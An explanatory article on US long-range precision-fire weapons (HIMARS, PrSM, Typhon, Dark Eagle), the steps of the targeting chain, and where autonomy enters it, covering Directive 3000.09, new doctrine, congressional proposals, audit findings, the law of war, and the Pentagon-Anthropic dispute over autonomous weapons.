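# Long-range precision fires and autonomy in the targeting chain

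## How a long-range strike is made and where people decide

Long-range precision fires are guided rockets and missiles that ground forces launch at targets tens to thousands of kilometres away. The term also covers the units that launch them. "Fires" is the military word for using rockets, missiles, artillery and similar weapons against targets at a distance. In 2022 the U.S. Army ranked long-range precision fires first among its plans for new tactical equipment, according to *Army programs promote strength, agility of Long Range Precision Fires* (Thompson, 2022).

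Armies are now testing uncrewed launchers, munitions that coordinate with one another in flight, and software that finds targets and matches weapons to them. Each takes over work that soldiers used to do. Whether that work includes the decision to attack depends on which part of the strike the machine carries out.

An infantryman can often see what he is shooting at, but a missile crew 300 kilometres from the target works from a set of coordinates and has to trust the people and sensors that produced them.

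### The weapons, by range

Guided rockets have the shortest range of these weapons. American soldiers fire them from the High Mobility Artillery Rocket System (HIMARS), a truck that carries a pod of rockets or missiles. The same truck fires ballistic missiles at targets on land or ships at sea, according to *US Army long-range fires make a splash on the frontline with China* (Woody, 2026). A ballistic missile burns its fuel early, climbs, and coasts down on a high arc. The Army is replacing its older ballistic missile, the Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS), which dates from the early 1990s, with the Precision Strike Missile (PrSM). *US Army awards Lockheed Martin $1.2B PrSM contract* (Peck, 2026) reports that PrSM was first used in combat in the 2026 Iran war. Lockheed Martin, which makes PrSM, is flight-testing a second version with a seeker, an onboard sensor that can lock on to moving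 vehicles and ships. The missile flew 350 kilometres in the first test, in March 2026, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Martin Wins Army Precision Strike Missile Deal*.

Typhon, a large trailer with four launch cells, fires two missiles that the Navy already had. The Tomahawk is a cruise missile, which flies low and level like a small aircraft. The SM-6, originally a naval air-defence missile, sank a target at sea during an exercise in Australia in July 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Typhon Mid-Range Capability (MRC) System* (2026) describes both missiles. The Army rushed Typhon into service because it had cancelled an upgrade to ATACMS and wanted a weapon that could sink ships at long distances, according to The Straits Times' *US Army fires first Tomahawk from Philippines in exercise*.

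Dark Eagle, a hypersonic missile, has the longest range. A rocket booster accelerates a glide body and drops away, and the glide body then manoeuvres in flight at more than five times the speed of sound. Rogoway (2025) reports in *New Dark Eagle Hypersonic Weapon Details Emerge* that an Army officer told the defence secretary the missile's warhead weighs under 30 pounds (about 14 kilograms).

| Weapon | Launcher | Reported range | Source |
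|---|---|---|---|
| Guided rockets | HIMARS | A few dozen miles | Woody |
| ATACMS | HIMARS and the older M270 | About 300 km | Peck |
| PrSM | HIMARS and M270 | 60 km to about 500 km | ExecutiveBiz, Peck |
| Tomahawk and SM-6 | Typhon | 500 to 2,000 km for the system as a whole | The Straits Times |
| Dark Eagle | Trailer | 2,775 km or 3,500 km | Rogoway |

Officials have given two ranges for Dark Eagle. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) still listed the lower one, 1,725 miles, in July 2026. The higher one comes from Lieutenant General Francisco Lozano, who runs the programme. Rogoway adds that militaries often deliberately understate the range of their missiles. Lozano said on 19 November 2026 that the first battery had all the equipment it needed for operations, according to El Cronista's *United States completes deployment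 of its new hypersonic missile*. The round number beside PrSM is partly left over from a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union that banned land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty, which lapsed only in 2019, would also have banned a Tomahawk on a Typhon trailer.

Flight times differ even more than ranges. Chavez (2026) reports in *US Army fires Tomahawk missile from new Typhon launcher during Philippines drill* that on 5 May 2026 a Typhon crew in the central Philippines fired a Tomahawk at a target about 600 kilometres away, and it landed roughly an hour later. By the Army's account, Dark Eagle covers its full range in under 20 minutes, which means at least 175 kilometres a minute if that range is 3,500 kilometres. PrSM's flight time can be roughly estimated by treating the missile as an object thrown at 45 degrees without air resistance, which stays up for √(2R/g)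 seconds, where R is the distance and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. For 300 kilometres that is about 250 seconds, a little over four minutes. A lorry doing 40 kilometres an hour covers less than 3 kilometres in that time. In an hour it covers 40, and a missile aimed at the place where it was parked would miss it.

### Why armies want them, and what "multi-domain" adds

The American demand comes largely from a fear that an enemy could keep US forces out of a region. China has a large and growing arsenal of missiles, and US commanders worry that it could deny their forces access to the Western Pacific in a war, Woody writes. Planners call this strategy "anti-access, area denial", and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army Long-Range Precision Fires* attributes it to Russia as well as China. A missile fired from land can hit an enemy's defences without a pilot having to fly into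 them. The targets Thompson lists for PrSM fit this purpose: air defences, missile launchers, command centres and places where troops assemble.

Land launchers can also, in principle, hide and move. In April 2026 US troops took a HIMARS to Itbayat, an island municipality in the Philippines about 100 miles from Taiwan. Typhon is harder to move, and the Army has been looking at smaller launchers, some of them uncrewed. China and Russia have condemned Typhon's presence in the Philippines, saying it fuels an arms race. The Congressional Research Service notes that their complaints could be a sign that the weapon deters.

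"Multi-domain" means working across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. For example, a satellite might find a ship and a missile fired from a beach might sink it. The Army has organised five Multi-Domain Task Forces around this idea, with long-range missiles as one component. When a reporter asked Major General Bernard Harrington, who commands such forces in the Pacific, how he would improve Typhon, he said he did not think about one particular system. He wanted options, including sensors, one-way attack drones and uncrewed boats, and cared which his staff could connect quickest, according to Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Typhon Passes Two and a Half Years in Philippine Inventory*.

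More options mean more work matching targets to weapons, which is tedious, done under time pressure and an obvious job for software. They also mean that the person who identifies a target and the person who fires at it may belong to different services, be on different continents and never speak to each other.

### One strike, step by step

The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. This sequence is the targeting chain, which soldiers often call the kill chain. NATO doctrine (2016) has a variant with an extra step, "exploit", before "assess". The U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) uses a four-part method (decide, detect, deliver, assess) and makes targeting a responsibility of command, with the staff taking part.

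Suppose one side in a war has mobile missile launchers that come out of hiding, fire and drive off. The other side has a HIMARS 300 kilometres away, loaded with PrSM. The people, places and timings that follow are invented.

The chain starts when someone *finds* a possible target. Suppose a radar satellite passes over a wooded valley at noon, and its image shows a long vehicle that wasn't in the morning's image. Software compares the two images and marks the spot, and an analyst looks at it. The vehicle is still only an "emerging target", a detection that merits evaluation. The analyst can discard it, keep looking, pass it to the planners for another day, or treat it as urgent. If it proves to be protected, it goes on the no-strike list, the register of places and objects that forces are not to attack. In this case, she treats it as urgent and sends it on as a target nomination, which proposes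 a strike but doesn't commit anyone to it.

To *fix* the target is to establish what it is and exactly where it is. A drone turns its camera on the valley, and a receiver elsewhere picks up radio traffic typical of a missile unit. An intelligence officer then makes the first judgement on which lives depend, that this is a missile launcher and not, for example, a mobile crane. This is called positive identification. It may rest on visual recognition, but the Joint Chiefs also accept electronic signals and other physical measurements, so the officer need not have seen a clear picture. Fixing the target also requires coordinates precise enough for the weapon and an estimate of how long the target will remain exposed, which the analysts put at forty minutes.

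Somebody then has to *track* the launcher while others deliberate. The drone stays overhead, and its crew or its software keeps the camera on the vehicle. Sensors are scarce and another unit wanted this drone, so a person has to decide where to use it. If cloud covers the valley for ten minutes and a similar vehicle then appears on the road, the staff can't assume it is the same one. They will probably have to fix the target again, and possibly find it again.

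Most of the human decisions fall in the fourth step, which doctrine calls *target*. It begins with validation, in which operations staff check that the launcher matches the commander's priorities, that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force), and that the site is on neither the no-strike list nor the restricted target list. Software can quickly compare coordinates with a list, but that comparison won't reveal a clinic that nobody entered on it.

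The staff must also estimate the harm to civilians, or "collateral damage". A farmhouse stands 200 metres from the launcher, so they must work out how far the fragments will fly and who is likely to be in the house at half past twelve. The harm depends partly on the weapon, so they make the estimate and choose the weapon together. Guided rockets fall well short of 300 kilometres. A Tomahawk, at the pace of the Philippine shot, would need half an hour of the forty minutes. Dark Eagle is fast enough, but a battery has at most eight missiles, and the authority to use them lies with US Strategic Command, which also commands nuclear forces and acts on direction from the national leadership. PrSM is suitable. The planners assess the risks and make sure that no friendly aircraft or troops are in the way.

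A military lawyer advises throughout on the law of war and on what the rules of engagement mean in this case, but whoever holds engagement authority makes the decision. Engagement authority is the power of a named commander or delegate to approve an attack on a target. In this strike, a brigadier general holds it. She has the identification, the estimate for the farmhouse, the lawyer's view and the knowledge that the launcher may fire within minutes. She could refuse, or ask for another look and risk losing the target, but she approves the attack.

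To *engage*, her headquarters sends an order, which the people firing must receive and understand. An officer at the battery then gives the firing command, which orders a particular launcher to fire. The general has already judged the target, and the battery officer separately judges whether the launcher is ready, whether it holds the right data, and whether the ground around it is clear of people. Neither he nor the crew in the cab can see the valley.

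Until launch, people at either end can stop the strike, and the staff must keep checking the target's identification throughout the engagement in case something changes. After launch, whether they can abort depends on the weapon. Operators can redirect a Tomahawk in flight, according to El Español's *EEUU lanza por primera vez un misil de crucero Tomahawk* (2026). If the missile in this strike has no link for receiving new commands, and a bus pulls up beside the launcher two minutes into the flight, the drone crew can see the bus but can't stop or divert the missile.

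Finally, the staff *assess* the result. The drone's picture shows an impact and a burning vehicle. This first assessment is provisional, and commanders do not generally order a second attack based on it, though a confirmed miss may justify one. The HIMARS has another missile in its pod. A fuller assessment, including the damage to the farmhouse, comes later if there is still a sensor over the valley.

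### Planned targets and sudden ones

Unlike the launcher in the valley, bridges and headquarters are usually not a surprise, so staffs prepare attacks on them over days. They follow a longer cycle that runs from the commander's objectives through analysis and weapon choice to tasking orders, which the Joint Chiefs call deliberate targeting. It produces planned targets, which are either scheduled for a set time or on call in case someone needs them. Staffs still go through the six steps on the day of the attack, but for a planned target they mostly use them to confirm or cancel earlier decisions.

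Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, which were not selected in time for the current cycle. It normally takes place within the current 24 hours of operations. The same checks apply, but there is much less time for them. The manual's remedy is to do as much of the coordination and decision-making as possible in advance. A senior commander sets out which kinds of target count as urgent, who may approve an attack on them, and how much risk to civilians is acceptable. For instance, the commander may accept more risk to hit weapons of mass destruction quickly in a major war, but the same strike may require slower, more detailed work in a limited operation.

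So when an officer approves a strike in three minutes, part of the decision may have been made several days earlier. That is a reasonable way to run a headquarters. It also means some of the human judgement already exists as the written criteria a programmer would need to automate it.

Most strikes may follow the hurried route rather than the careful one. In *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting*, retired Brigadier General Mark Odom reports that in multiple Warfighter exercises (large command-post exercises), divisions dropped their planned targets on the day and struck whatever appeared. He adds that the divisions did not record results separately for planned and unplanned targets, so they could not tell which process had produced the damage. This is one officer's account of exercises, and real campaigns may differ.

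Organisation also affects speed. An aircraft that carries both a camera and a bomb can complete the first five steps by itself, with much shorter coordination and approval. A ground launcher firing at 300 kilometres depends on sensors operated by others, and exchanging messages with them takes time. Much of the software armies are now buying is meant to shorten that delay.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

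The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) provides the standard American definitions. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected.

The strike on the valley was semi-autonomous by this test, even though nobody could intervene after launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) also classifies "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, because a person identifies the target first. The classification depends on who selected the target, not on how much of the flight the missile controls itself.

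A second set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to supervised autonomous weapons, and "out of the loop" to weapons that need no operator after activation. These pairings can mislead because the directive, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person supervises it and can stop it.

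Both vocabularies have weaknesses. "Specific groups of targets" can be narrow or wide. If the general approves an attack on the launcher at these coordinates, the seeker has little left to determine, but if she approves an attack on any launcher in the valley, the seeker's software has to tell a launcher from a crane, which was the intelligence officer's job. "On the loop" applies only if the person has time to react and a working connection, so an operator who loses the link to an uncrewed system is no longer on the loop. "In the loop" means that somebody has to act, but it doesn't specify how much that person checks. Because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, that person may approve a strike by simply pressing a key.

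### Four places where autonomy can enter

Software could take over parts of the strike on the valley in four places, and the risks differ from one to the next.

One step is moving the launcher. The HIMARS had to drive to a firing point and leave quickly afterwards, before the enemy fired back. An uncrewed launcher might follow a crewed truck or find its own route, and Thompson writes that the Army's 2022 prototype could do both. If the driving system fails, a vehicle carrying live missiles could hit someone, get stuck, or stop responding to commands. Such a failure doesn't affect whom the missiles are aimed at.

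To fire the launcher, someone has to load the target data, raise the pod, confirm that the surroundings are clear and give the firing command. In remote fire control, a person still does this, but from a distance and without a direct view of the surroundings. The launch becomes autonomous when software runs the sequence and fires as soon as an approved order arrives. Such a launcher can still be a semi-autonomous weapon, provided that a person selected the target. The dangers are that the launcher acts on a false or garbled order, that it fires while a soldier is standing behind it, and that the battery officer is no longer among the people who can stop the strike.

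Munition guidance has been automatic for decades because people could not steer a ballistic missile by hand. Munitions now work out more in flight. Some missiles fly to fixed coordinates that people gave them, but one with a seeker, like the second version of PrSM, corrects for a target that has moved since launch. Munitions that share data can also divide tasks among themselves. All of this is still guidance as long as the munition is heading for the target a person picked.

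The directive draws its line at the choice of target, and the software involved in that choice can run almost anywhere. It may run in a headquarters, where it marks vehicles on satellite images, ranks them and proposes a weapon for each, and a general approves or refuses. It may also run in the munition. A missile that arrives over the valley, detects three vehicles and selects one has chosen a target, even if its makers describe the function as guidance. The three soldiers in a HIMARS cab may be firing at the coordinates of a target that software found, identified and put at the top of a list, and they can't tell from the cab, so the presence of a human crew doesn't prove that people chose the target.

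## What doctrine, policy and law require of the human decision

In the United States, the main rule on who may choose a target is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which also provides the standard definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, and the department reissued it in January 2023. Targeting doctrine, presidential orders, acts of Congress and the law of war also apply. All of these set out what should happen, so a rule that a general must use her judgment is not evidence that she used it.

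### Directive 3000.09

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the term is flexible, and the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This flexibility makes sense because a gun that shoots down incoming rockets has seconds to work in, while a staff planning an attack on a bridge has days. But it also makes the standard hard to breach, since an official who wants to approve a weapon can nearly always argue that its level of human judgment is appropriate.

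The directive does not require a human in the loop. The department uses "human judgment" to mean judgment about how, when, where and why people use a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. US policy also does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

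The firmer requirements concern testing and design. A weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to fool it. It has to finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch functions on and off. The glossary lists many possible failures, including jamming, decoys, coding errors and human mistakes. It adds that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, because the lowest possible risk would come from never firing.

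Autonomous weapons must also pass senior review twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman must approve it. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and that lawyers have reviewed it. If developers later make substantial changes to the algorithms, the intended targets or the operating environment, the weapon needs a new review.

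Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects rather than people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by firing at objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which would cover some jammers.

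Under the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, an army could mount a gun on an uncrewed launcher to shoot down approaching drones automatically without senior review, as long as an operator could stop the gun. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for any weapon in "cases of urgent military need". The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any such waiver.

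It is unclear how often officials have used the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that identified no weapon that had gone through it, and notes that an official at a January 2023 briefing declined to say whether any had. The Pentagon may have built nothing that needed the review, or it may have built such a weapon without disclosing it. Congress has since required a yearly report to its defence committees, until 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

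The 2023 reissue changed less than its critics or supporters might have wished. It added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, and Breaking Defense (2023) concluded that this turned a vague process into a procedure people could follow, without imposing major new limits. Human Rights Watch objected that the waiver and other loopholes remained. The 2012 definition, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, described a weapon that needs no further intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 definition uses only "operator", but the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

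### Three weapons under the definitions

An uncrewed launcher could drive itself to a firing point, receive coordinates that a general has approved, and fire without anyone pressing a button. Under the directive it would still be semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target and the launcher's software can't substitute another. The definition lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions that software may perform in a semi-autonomous weapon, provided that operators keep control over the choice of target. The army would have to test this launcher and have lawyers review it, but it could skip the senior review if the launcher had no mode for picking its own targets.

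Suppose an officer approves attacks on four enemy launchers in four places. Six munitions divide the launchers among themselves in flight, and the two spares go to any launcher the others miss. This is also semi-autonomous, because the directive allows software to prioritise targets that an operator has already selected. The officer may also approve a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, without listing every vehicle.

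A target group can break up before the weapons reach it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. If they may, their software has to decide which tanks in the area belonged to the original formation, and that is hard to distinguish from selecting targets.

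A missile sent to search a valley for any mobile launcher is easier to classify. Under the directive, a general class of targets, or a type such as a particular model of tank, is not a specific target group. The missile is therefore an autonomous weapon and needs the senior review, even if a general approved the search and set its boundaries.

Homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch are an exception. They count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The directive calls the area in view the "acquisition basket". How well this works depends on the age of the coordinates. A warship doing 30 knots can move about 3.7 kilometres in four minutes, roughly a PrSM's flight time over 300 kilometres, so it will be somewhere in a circle of about 43 square kilometres. During the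 hour that a Tomahawk took to fly 600 kilometres in the Philippines, the same ship could move more than 55 kilometres, and the circle grows to about 9,700 square kilometres unless somebody sends the missile a newer position. The larger circle is much more likely to contain a civilian ship too, such as a ferry. A missile that is semi-autonomous over an empty sea can therefore be closer to autonomous when other ships are around.

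Whether a person makes the final decision to attack can depend on settings and orders as well as engineering. Just Security gives the example of Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but operators have used it with a person making the final decision. The Pentagon treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous for the senior review. Still, the exemption from that review depends on how the developers intend the weapon to work, and an army at war could change how it intends to use a weapon faster than it could change the hardware.

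The directive has a larger gap in its coverage of headquarters software because it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. A program that finds vehicles on satellite images, ranks them and recommends a missile for each seems to fall outside it, although the program may have more influence on who dies than the missile's seeker. Just Security points out that it is also unclear how the directive would classify software "agents" that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

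### New doctrine and an overdue directive

Targeting software comes under joint targeting doctrine instead. The Joint Staff rewrote that doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the new version, so the latest public edition is from 2018. Outsiders know the revision only from the passages that Bloomberg News quoted after reviewing it, in a story that NDTV carried in June.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from humans initiating actions, as they do now, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". For weapons, this is called moving from in the loop to on the loop. At one point the chapter also suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". But the Joint Staff warns in the same publication against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It writes that AI-enhanced decisions raise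 "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it doesn't supply. An appendix adds that automation is no substitute for human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use.

The sentence about AI initiating actions comes from a chapter about the future, and doctrine can't exempt a weapon from Directive 3000.09. The Joint Staff also gave more space to reducing civilian harm in the revision, which came out weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. But officers study doctrine and programme managers cite it when they ask for money, so a vision of the future carries more weight there than it would in a magazine. Asked about the change, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the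 department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That is a stronger promise than the directive makes, but it was made in a press statement, which is not binding, and it doesn't specify which decisions are critical.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The new version must ensure that the department adopts AI deliberately and that its AI systems respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's wider policy, under which agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers to using AI quickly, but also to test their systems and keep them controllable, which means being able to monitor them and take corrective action. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "human judgment" or require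 the directive to keep it, though the new version may still do so.

The 90-day deadline for reissuing the directive passed on 3 September. No new version had been made public by early December 2026, so the 2023 version remains the only one that outsiders can apply. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the new text without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. In either case, the law requires it to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days.

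Other plans have gone ahead. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want a new four-star headquarters for uncrewed weapons to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army has ordered its staff to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires", among other systems, by fiscal 2028. Autonomous fires are the kind of weapon that the missing directive would govern.

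### What Congress has asked for and what auditors found

A week after the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons, or recommendations from targeting software, from causing attacks on American troops. He asked whether the Pentagon had studied the possibility that an enemy might deliberately provoke an accident so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces, and how the department was weighing speed against that danger. He also asked about safeguards for civilians in host countries, whether allies are briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether anyone in the group that develops these weapons works full-time on civilian harm. The questions about allies are pressing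 for long-range missiles because launchers such as Typhon are based in other countries.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had by then drafted its own rules in the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes them. The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control if something failed. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. Nobody could use AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The rules would also write into law the senior review that policy already requires.

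Most of this came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the committee's draft. The committee supported autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would also give the job of checking the weapons to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

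The record-keeping rule may be the most useful part. After a bad strike, investigators need to know what the software detected and why it ranked one vehicle above another, and they can't reconstruct this from a general's signature. The supervision rule would be hard to apply to a missile that has no link for receiving commands, and its effect would largely depend on how the Pentagon interpreted it. None of these provisions is in force. The House and Senate have to agree on a common text and the president has to sign it, and in early October the bill was still unsettled. The National Law Review noted at the time that another section of the Senate draft, which would create a command for robotic systems, had no counterpart in the House.

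The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how the Pentagon carries out its existing rules. Its report of 14 October 2026 covers "responsible AI" in general rather than missiles, but the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's responsible AI strategy. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the strategy's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of February. A council meant to help different parts of the department apply the rules did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

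GAO also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets on the battlefield. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that four told the auditors their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use, but a careful team should find some. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, several were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. Even so, the officials were describing their own projects and had little reason to make them look worse. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fill the posts and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

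### The law of war when the target changes

Military lawyers work with older rules that don't mention software. The fullest written version is in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic principles as binding.

*Distinction* means forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. *Precautions* are the feasible steps attackers must take to verify the target and spare civilians, including cancelling an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. *Weapons review* requires a state to examine whether a new weapon would be lawful to use at all.

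These rules are harder to apply to a long-range strike because minutes or hours pass between approval and impact. The general in the earlier example approved an attack on a missile launcher in a wooded valley. She judged that one vehicle to be a military objective, but her missile is flying to a point on a map. If the launcher leaves and a timber lorry parks in its place, the missile will reach the correct coordinates and hit a vehicle she never approved as a target. A seeker might protect the lorry driver if it could detect that the launcher was gone and the missile could then steer itself into an empty field. The US government made a version of this argument in a March 2018 white paper, which said that automated identification and tracking can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. The argument is sound if the seeker can tell a launcher from a lorry under camouflage nets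 and in bad weather, but it is weaker when the seeker is allowed to look for a replacement target.

Proportionality is harder to delegate to a weapon, because it requires more than recognising an object. The general had an estimate of the harm to the nearby farmhouse. Suppose the missile flies on and finds another launcher two kilometres down the road, beside a clinic. It may identify the launcher correctly, but nobody has weighed destroying it against the harm to the clinic. Commanders can address this by estimating the harm in advance for the whole search area and period, and approving the search only if an attack anywhere in that area would be acceptable. This is possible in open desert or on an empty stretch of sea, but in a town the spot where an attack would do the most harm would usually rule it out. The directive's requirement that a weapon complete its engagement within an intended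 time and area makes most sense as a way to keep attacks within the limits where the estimate holds.

The duty to cancel an attack applies only as far as cancelling is feasible. If a missile has no data link and a bus pulls up beside the target launcher two minutes after firing, nobody breaks the law by failing to recall the missile. But the choice of weapon is also a precaution. A slower missile that operators can redirect, such as a Tomahawk, gives the staff a chance to react, while a faster one leaves less time for a bus to arrive. Which is safer depends on the place and on whether a drone is still watching it.

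The directive requires a preliminary legal review before formal development of an autonomous weapon and a complete one before fielding. In these reviews, lawyers can assess whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully in the conditions its makers expect. They can't judge a particular strike, and their conclusions become outdated as the software changes. The Congressional Research Service notes that if machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the Pentagon has to test it again.

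American officials insist that people remain responsible for an unlawful attack, whether they are commanders, operators or those who design or approve the weapon, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. No one in the debate seriously proposes holding the weapon itself responsible, but holding a person responsible can be difficult in practice. In the case of the scattered tanks, Just Security finds it unclear whether, or how, the commander who approved the original attack would answer for what the swarm did next.

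*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) reports that the UN human rights office doubts machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, and that the International Committee of the Red Cross warns that it is hard to predict and limit what autonomous weapons will do. Both concerns apply much more to a missile that searches a valley for a target than to an uncrewed launcher that fires at fixed coordinates.

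### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon bases its case for keeping its options open partly on the accuracy argument and partly on what its rivals might do. Senior officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Autonomous weapons could also work where an enemy has jammed communications, which is where a missile force cut off from its headquarters would need them. Hegseth made the case for speed more bluntly in a January 2026 speech, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

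That month he also ordered that companies selling AI to the department accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which said its model Claude was the department's most widely used, refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's leading AI models were not reliable enough to power them.

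On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the department to label the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic sued on 9 March. A district court provisionally sided with the company on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court denied its request for a stay, which the Congressional Research Service describes as undoing the lower court's order. In June the president made the government's view general policy. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system on which the armed forces depend, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

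The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was over the narrow question of who decides whether autonomous weapons are reliable. The Pentagon's own directive requires them to be, and the Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude or any similar model inside one. The government has a fair point that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the country fights, and that a commander can't rely on a supplier who might withdraw a tool in the middle of a war. Anthropic also has a fair point that the maker of a model may know better than the buyer how it fails, and that "any lawful use" is a very wide permission when no law prohibits the weapon.

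### Geneva, and what other states want

The Red Cross wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and that restricts the rest. A missile searching for launchers or ships would probably fall under the restrictions, unless its behaviour was too hard to predict. The coalition Stop Killer Robots similarly wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. Before the Geneva conference of November 2026, it and Amnesty International joined Human Rights Watch in calling for states to negotiate such a treaty within a year (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

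European governments differ mostly over wording. In 2022 France, Germany and several of their neighbours proposed to outlaw weapons that operate entirely outside human control and to regulate the others. Britain's defence ministry uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is close to the American formula, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site. In September 2025, 42 states backed the stricter phrase "meaningful human control". Ukraine, which has more reason than most to want such weapons, was among the countries that supported a binding protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

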